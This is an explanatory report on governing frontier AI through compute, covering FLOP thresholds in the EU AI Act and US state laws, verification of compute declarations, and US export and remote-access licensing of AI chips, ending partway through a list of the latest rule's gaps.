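# Compute-based governance of frontier AI: thresholds, declarations, permits and inference-only retrofits

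## What compute is and why governments can count it

Compute-based governance regulates artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers train and run the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, on thousands of specialised chips, and "compute" is the computing power those chips supply. AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone can copy data and algorithms across a border in minutes, while thousands of chips have to be physically moved. The EU and some US states already attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. More ambitious versions, such as treaties under which rival states would inspect each other's data centres, have only been proposed.

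### Units, and one calculation

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total number of FLOPs measures the size of a training run, and the number per second measures the speed of a chip.

Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts count them in equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much AI hardware exists, explains the conversion in *AI Chip Users* (2026). Analysts divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is only a rough measure of how useful a chip is. The newsletter ChinaTalk uses it in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*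 but warns that memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software also matter.

Going from chips to the size of a training run takes a few lines of arithmetic. The H100 has a rating of about 15,800 in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each. Dividing by 16 gives a peak of roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A common assumption is 40% utilisation, which leaves 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For a run of 10^26 FLOP:

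- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 H100s

The 40% figure is realistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each group of 128 H100s processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) every 6.2 seconds. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, each chip performed almost exactly 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

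This estimate depends on its assumptions. At 30% utilisation, the same run needs about 39,000 chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast, could cut the number substantially. A smaller cluster could also do the run more slowly, with 2,900 H100s finishing in 1,000 days. A limit on cluster size therefore restrains a violator who is willing to wait much less than a limit on the FLOP in a training run does.

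### Training, inference and the traffic between chips

Frontier models go through two main kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a model with its parameters fixed to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers.

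Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, since the model has to produce all those attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the proportions for one recent model. Pretraining used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, which is roughly twice as many chip-days, and for each chip that updated the model, another 3.9 to 5.4 ran inference. About four-fifths of the chips in that phase were therefore doing work that looks, on any single chip, like serving customers. Regulators who want to forbid training but allow inference have to decide which category those chips fall into.

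The two activities differ in how much the chips must communicate. To train quickly, developers run many copies of a model side by side, each on its own share of the data. After every batch, each copy has its own correction to every parameter, and the copies must average these corrections before continuing, or their parameters will diverge. Each copy's corrections contain about as much data as the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes, which each 128-chip group had to send and receive every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.

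Copies of a model running inference don't need to exchange data with each other. They only receive questions and return answers as text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the same group of chips would need about 85 kilobytes a second of bandwidth for inference, around 1.5 million times less than for training. This gap is the physical basis for every proposal to permit inference while blocking training, although newer training methods narrow it a great deal.

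Data centres typically house chips in racks, tall cabinets with their own power and cooling. One current design, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, holds 72 chips in 18 trays, and its internal links carry 130 terabytes a second in total, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). This bandwidth lets chips in the same rack exchange data almost without constraint.

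The rack connects to two separate networks. In Meta's training clusters, the backend connects chips in different racks and carries the training traffic, while the frontend brings in data and takes out logs and saved copies of the model (Meta, 2024). The frontend is also the general-purpose connection, which makes it the natural route for requests from users. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips has a capacity of 800 gigabits a second per chip on the backend and 200 on the frontend.

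The frontend is the slower network, but across 72 chips it still carries a total of 1.8 terabytes a second, more than ten times what the Llama group needed for its corrections. Preventing training on such racks would therefore require throttling the frontend as well as unplugging the backend.

### The argument for governing compute, then and now

The case for regulating AI through chips took its present form in 2023 and 2024. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model in their memory, so that inspectors could later check the snapshots against the developer's account of how the model was trained. The same year, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk made the case for a general audience, proposing a registry of chips and their owners much like those for cars.

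Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument the form that later writers mostly repeat. It starts from the premise that compute matters: more of it has reliably produced more capable models, and the amount behind notable systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. They then name four properties that make it governable:

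- Large concentrations of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- Chips are excludable. Whoever holds one can cut everyone else off from it, which is not true of a published algorithm.
- Computing power is quantifiable, in chips and in operations per second.
- The supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

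A regulator would step in during development, before any harmful use, because a finished model is a file that thieves can steal, and a single copy runs on so few chips that nobody would notice it.

Chips are still physical objects in 2026, and the global count has improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Finding out where the chips are is much harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) searched public sources for individual systems and estimates that it found only 10–20% of existing capacity.

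States with access to sales records should do far better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China together could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The untraced 1.5% of 15 million H100-equivalents would still be 225,000, nearly eight times as many as the 10^26 run in the calculation above requires.

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated, while chip design has become less American. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute tracked by Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, up from 63% in early 2024. In 2023 the Asterisk article noted that every designer of advanced chips was based in the United States, so Washington could impose a regime almost alone. Nvidia now describes itself as effectively shut out of China's data-centre market,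 and the analysts TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of that country's high-end sales in 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports. Huawei is still small by world standards. It shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, but that one quarter's output would cover the 29,000-chip run more than four times over.

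The claim that dangerous training needs a conspicuous number of chips has held up least well, at least for any fixed amount of training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. At 40% utilisation, the whole 2023 fleet would have needed four weeks to perform 10^26 FLOP, while the 2025 fleet would need about 41 hours. Last year's capabilities keep getting easier to reproduce, but the newest models remain hard to build discreetly because frontier training keeps growing as well. Meta went from clusters of 4,000 chips to one of 129,000 in under two years.

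In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that it is probably not viable to prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or capability indefinitely. They see oversight of the frontier as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This seems the most defensible version of the argument today, but it leaves out small specialised models that are dangerous without much compute, a gap that Sastry and colleagues acknowledged from the start.

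### Are the declared uses true, and is anything undeclared?

Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. Shavit borrowed two terms from computer security, calling the party whose compute is checked the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Within one country, the prover might be a company and the verifier a regulator; under a treaty, both could be governments. Shavit assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant.

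Baker and colleagues build their framework around the two basic ways such a prover can cheat. It can declare compute and then lie about it or hope nobody examines it, or it can leave compute out of the declaration.

To check the declared uses, the verifier must establish that the chips ran the stated work, and then that this work was allowed, since a prover could honestly declare a training run that breaks the rules. Totals alone may not settle the second point. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, says that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough to guard against covert development.

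A verifier looking for undeclared compute also has to search both for hidden work inside known data centres and for data centres or scattered chips it doesn't know about. A rational cheat will pick the less risky route, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest part. Excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if a prover can keep a large undeclared one. Baker and colleagues outline six separate layers of checks, from features on the chip to whistleblowers, but aim to cover only uses on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over several months, because smaller violations start to become hard to distinguish from measurement error.

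Experts disagree on whether hardware for such checks between rival states is feasible. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports that the most optimistic experts think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

### Thresholds, declarations, permits and technical restrictions

Governments can attach quite different kinds of rule to a count of chips or operations, and public debate tends to run them together.

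A compute threshold is an amount of computation, measured in FLOP, or a cluster size above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. It determines whom a rule covers but does not by itself prevent anyone from training a model. Its effect depends mostly on what the rule requires or prohibits.

In a compute declaration, a company or state reports what chips it holds, where they are or what it uses them for, while its work continues. For example, the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which a later administration revoked, required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters.

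A permit requires approval before the activity begins. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines how this could work through cloud companies, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, according to Epoch AI. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing access to the chips. A licensing system could then restrict large-scale compute access to registered developers.

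Technical restrictions change what the hardware can do. Sastry and colleagues discuss, for example, a physical limit on the networking between chips, so that a cluster cannot grow past a set size. Such a limit depends less on the owner's honesty than a declaration does, but inspectors have to find the chips, fit the limit and make sure that nobody removes it.

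## Training thresholds in the EU AI Act and US state laws

The training thresholds that legislators have enacted so far impose duties on developers that train a model above them, mostly to test the model, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers that take on these duties may still train at any scale. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. Only a draft treaty would cap training, with limits at 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. US export licences restrict who gets the chips, whatever the size of the training run.

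### The first US attempts

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 contained the first compute threshold that any government put into effect. Companies had to report to the federal government on the training, security and safety test results of any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

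California's legislature had meanwhile adopted the same 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill. The bill at first used compute alone, but by the time it passed, it also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. A fine-tuned (further trained) version of a covered model would have counted as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, but the idea of combining a compute threshold with a dollar-based test of size survived.

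### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally belongs in the lower tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP. Lower-tier duties mostly cover documentation and copyright.

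The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the law uses training compute as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 2,900 H100s would reach that threshold in 100 days.

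A company in the upper tier must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the lower-tier paperwork but not from these requirements.

#### What goes into the total

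As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes:

- pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters
- generating artificial training data that is not public, including data the developer throws away (if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count)
- the training of earlier models whose parameters the developer merged into the new one or used as its starting point

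Several large items stay out of the total:

- safety evaluations and other diagnostic work
- research experiments that contribute only through what the staff learn from them
- training a reward model, which scores the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning
- training the parent model in distillation, a technique in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger one

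A model's training compute total depends heavily on whether it includes the attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reads the Act as counting inference during training. On that reading, the total includes the compute from the four-fifths of Beam's reinforcement-learning chips that were running inference. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, so leaving out reinforcement learning would have roughly halved that model's total.

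Providers may choose their own method of estimation. The guidelines describe two. The first works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak operations per second and the average utilisation. They can also use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. By that rule, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so training in 8-bit arithmetic reduces chip-days but not the operation count.

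The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

#### Notice, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers usually know they will cross it before they do. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their total training compute before the large pretraining run starts, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. The notice gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it.

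The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, so the provider can try to rebut it in the same notice. The provider bears the burden of proving, with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission still considers a risky model risky when it has good safeguards. The duties continue after the provider files a rebuttal, until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument.

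The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. This lets the EU apply its stricter rules to capable models trained with little compute.

#### When someone else changes the model

As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, and the model is in the upper tier, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the upper tier's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

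If a model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a second company that knows this figure could use 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it and stay below the one-third threshold, even though that is nearly twice the compute that triggers the presumption for a new model. The one-third criterion is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could depart from it in such a case. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either threshold, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion.

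#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law of July 2026 postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

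The European Commission may now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It may also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, although its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with companies as the first choice. Even a recall, which takes a model off the market, doesn't stop the company from training another one.

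Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

The requirements for compliance remain somewhat unclear. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Most of the relevant companies have instead signed a voluntary code of practice, which helps them show compliance but lacks the legal presumption of conformity that a standard would provide.

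### California, New York and Illinois

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts compute from the original training run and from the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have the heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of their models.

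New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act bill in June 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who will have to publish safety frameworks, and that the state has already opened registration for them.

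| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties | $500 million |
| How the authority learns who is covered | Notice with an estimate of the total | Published documents | Registration |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
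| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under the other two state laws, outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers publish.

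Fines under the US state laws are far smaller than those under the EU AI Act. A million-dollar fine will not change the plans of a company with billions in revenue, so the state laws must work mainly through publicity, whistleblowers and the legal risk of publishing false statements.

### How a regulator finds out

All of these laws rely on developers to count their own training compute. None requires metering on the chips, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to file its total with the state. The EU comes closest to checking the count, since the Commission can request the documents behind an estimate and can designate a model whose developer failed to notify it, but the Commission has to suspect a problem first.

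The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives it as 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's list of topics does not include compute totals.

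This reliance on self-reporting probably matters little for the biggest developers. A company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP would have to understate its total tenfold to fall below the EU threshold. Anyone who knew roughly how many chips it used, and for how long, could detect that with the hardware formula above. Audited reports of how a company divides its compute, discussed later, would make such a lie even harder.

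The compute count is much less reliable near the threshold, where the 30% margin, the choice of method and the treatment of synthetic data can each determine whether a model exceeds it. Companies with models near the threshold tend to be the smaller ones, and an undercount would exempt a model that is by definition not among the largest.

Models that never reach the market are a bigger gap. Ord points out that the EU threshold leads to oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market, so a laboratory could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. The Commission narrows this gap somewhat by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it sells to others. A model used purely for research would still escape oversight. The California law goes further because its risk summaries cover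 internal use.

### Why legislators chose training compute

Pistillo and colleagues give the fullest legal defence of these thresholds. They mainly argue that performance generally rises with training compute, with occasional surprises, and that better performance brings more potential for harm. A company can also estimate compute before training, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Because frontier training is so expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities, small companies and individual researchers without separate exemptions.

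This argument is probably strongest on timing. A developer can estimate training compute while the chips are still on order, before there is a model to test for dangerous capabilities.

Pistillo and colleagues want the compute threshold to act as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the number. They do not claim that compute measures risk precisely. Much criticism of thresholds applies to using them for more than this kind of filtering. But even a filter has to select roughly the right models, and that has become harder to ensure.

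### A fixed line and a moving frontier

When the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in 2023, few models had been trained with that much compute. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. OpenAI's entire 2025 fleet, as Epoch AI estimates it, could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four hours. There is no comparably recent estimate of how many models will pass the 10^26 threshold. Ord wrote in October 2025 that thresholds of this kind singled out "a handful of systems", but training runs keep growing, so the number is unlikely to stay that small.

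The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The threshold in the law was still 10^25 in late July 2026.

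Raising the threshold isn't an obvious improvement, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in a little over three years. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the law is meant to monitor the most advanced models, but fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to catch any model that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

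The EU has chosen a relative standard. The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but a capability that counted as a systemic risk one year can later fall outside the presumption simply because other models have overtaken it.

### Distillation and inference

Distillation makes the problem worse because it transfers capability to a new model without transferring the compute that produced it. In a hypothetical example under the EU's counting rules, training a teacher model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of training data for a student, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at about two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that data takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

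The student's total is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the EU threshold. The teacher's own training used more than fifty times as much, but does not count towards this total. The student may match its teacher in the areas that the material covers, though not in everything. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so a company that distils its own system may still have the duties that apply to the teacher. The gap in the rules' coverage is widest when someone other than the teacher's provider does the distilling.

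Inference compute also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best, and both improve results without adding to the training total. Ord cites work by Epoch AI suggesting that ten times as much inference can be worth between three and ten times as much pretraining. At those rates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need between 10 and about 125 times the usual inference to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

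*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took approximately 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a third of the EU threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. It was widely used and performed near the frontier of its day, but would have triggered neither the EU threshold nor the American ones. The model is now old, and one example cannot show how often this happens.

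Ord gives two reasons not to abandon training thresholds even though extra inference can also make models more capable. First, the gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Second, models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems are still likely to be the ones that used the most compute.

Neither reason does much to ease concerns about misuse. Ord notes that someone could scale up inference by a factor of 100,000 if only a few tasks needed it, and a person looking for information on chemical or biological weapons needs strong performance on only a few tasks.

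A training threshold still identifies the leading models, but it is less and less informative about the models below it. That is tolerable in a law meant to track what the frontier companies are doing, though it is a serious flaw in any law meant to find every dangerous model.

### Proposed repairs

The revenue tests in the state laws apply to the company rather than the model. As training gets cheaper, they protect small developers better than compute thresholds do, and a company can't avoid them by distilling its models or relying on inference. However, they don't cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products yet. California applies its revenue test in addition to its compute threshold, so a high-revenue company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations is outside the law.

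Capability tests would directly measure what regulators care about. The EU could introduce them under the existing Act, using its power to designate models and add benchmarks, whereas SB 53 leaves no room for them, as Ord observes. The tests would have to allow generous inference compute, since a model that fails at one attempt may succeed with a thousand. The EU already asks developers to take inference compute into account in its code of practice. Capability tests can't replace the early notice that compute thresholds provide, so the sensible arrangement seems to be the one the EU has partly built, in which regulators use compute to decide who must report before training and tests to decide what happens afterwards.

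Ord also considers a two-part threshold that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that were trained to use heavy inference. This would have covered DeepSeek-R1. But it would lose much of the simplicity that makes thresholds attractive, because "trained for heavy inference" is a matter of judgement and now describes a large share of new models.

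Caparelli Piochi would regulate inference itself. Developers would declare the most reasoning a customer can set for a single call to the model and run their dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. Signed technical specifications and logs would support the declaration. The proposal needs no research breakthrough, and it would fix a defect in tests that developers run at one low setting.

This approach has two large gaps, though. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users run it on their own chips and choose their own budgets, so the declaration becomes only a note in the documentation. A limit per call also does little about AI agents, which Caparelli Piochi says can make hundreds of calls for a single task. Customers can get around a modest limit by making more calls. A budget for a whole task or account would be more meaningful, but only the company running the model could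 enforce it.

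## US licences for chips, rented computing and models

The EU and state laws let a developer train at any scale if it accepts certain duties. US export controls instead require an official to approve a transaction before it happens, which makes them the closest thing to a permit system for compute now in force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. A company that wants to export controlled chips applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a published policy, either with a presumption of denial or case by case. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), on which an H100 scores about 15,800. The controls still apply after the chips leave the United States, so they also bind foreign companies that resell the chips or build them into servers.

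### The Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the most ambitious version in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, while Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained largely shut out. Every other country got a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double through an agreement with Washington, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 chips, needed no licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains.

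At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. The quotas would therefore have limited a country's share of the world's compute without ruling out a very large training run there. Companies would also have needed a licence under the rule to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that BIS did not say what would come next. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

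Older controls stayed in place throughout. They required licences for about 40 countries, and for companies anywhere with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Some exporters were unsure whether the requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad still applied. BIS confirmed in guidance that it did, Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June. The administration floated a broader licensing scheme in March 2026, but it never took effect, and the list of about 40 countries was still the baseline when BIS issued its next major rule in November.

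### Can a licence separate inference chips from training chips?

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after Washington tightened its export limits in October 2023. The chip performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 15% of the H100's rate, but it reads from memory at 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. On paper, that makes it a poor chip for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed, but a good one for inference. Memory speed often limits inference because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token, although arithmetic matters more when it serves many users at once. The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

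The distinction holds for pretraining. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 195,000 H20s, compared with 29,000 H100s. A buyer using H20s would also need far more power and networking, but the chip's limits don't make the run impossible.

The distinction mostly disappears for reinforcement learning. As noted earlier, about four-fifths of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning were running inference. A laboratory could move that share of the work onto inference chips, though it would need more of them because they are slower than Beam's. It could also use inference chips to generate synthetic training data, or to run a finished model many times to find out which changes are worth making in the next one.

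A limit on a chip's arithmetic speed makes pretraining more expensive but does not prevent developers from using the chip for training. It has less effect as they use more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

The next US rule largely dropped the distinction. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic performance and has more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, which the law firm Pillsbury gives as 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 is well within both, and has more than six times the H20's arithmetic performance.

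BIS relied on conditions instead. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and every shipment must be tested before it leaves the country.

The volume condition limits China's share of a product rather than the computing power China can acquire. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, and together these chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

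### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and train models on them over the internet, without importing any. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. In May 2025 it warned only that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of weapons or military-intelligence use.

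On 19 November 2026 BIS published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, that closes much of this gap. It took effect the same day, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for companies from restricted countries. If a data centre with chips already in place starts to provide that much computing to such companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its approval, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

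Restricted companies are those headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and those whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. Read literally, the rule's preamble also covers a great deal of ordinary business by data centre customers from unrestricted countries. Under the passage quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may be necessary when such a customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

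The exporter must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Exporters that don't need a licence must still warn the recipient that a later change of use would require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

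Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year. ChinaTalk reports that BIS will consider them case by case and has not listed the factors it will weigh.

There are two notable gaps in coverage:

- Data centres inside the United States are outside the rule, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. American companies' data centres abroad have no such exemption.
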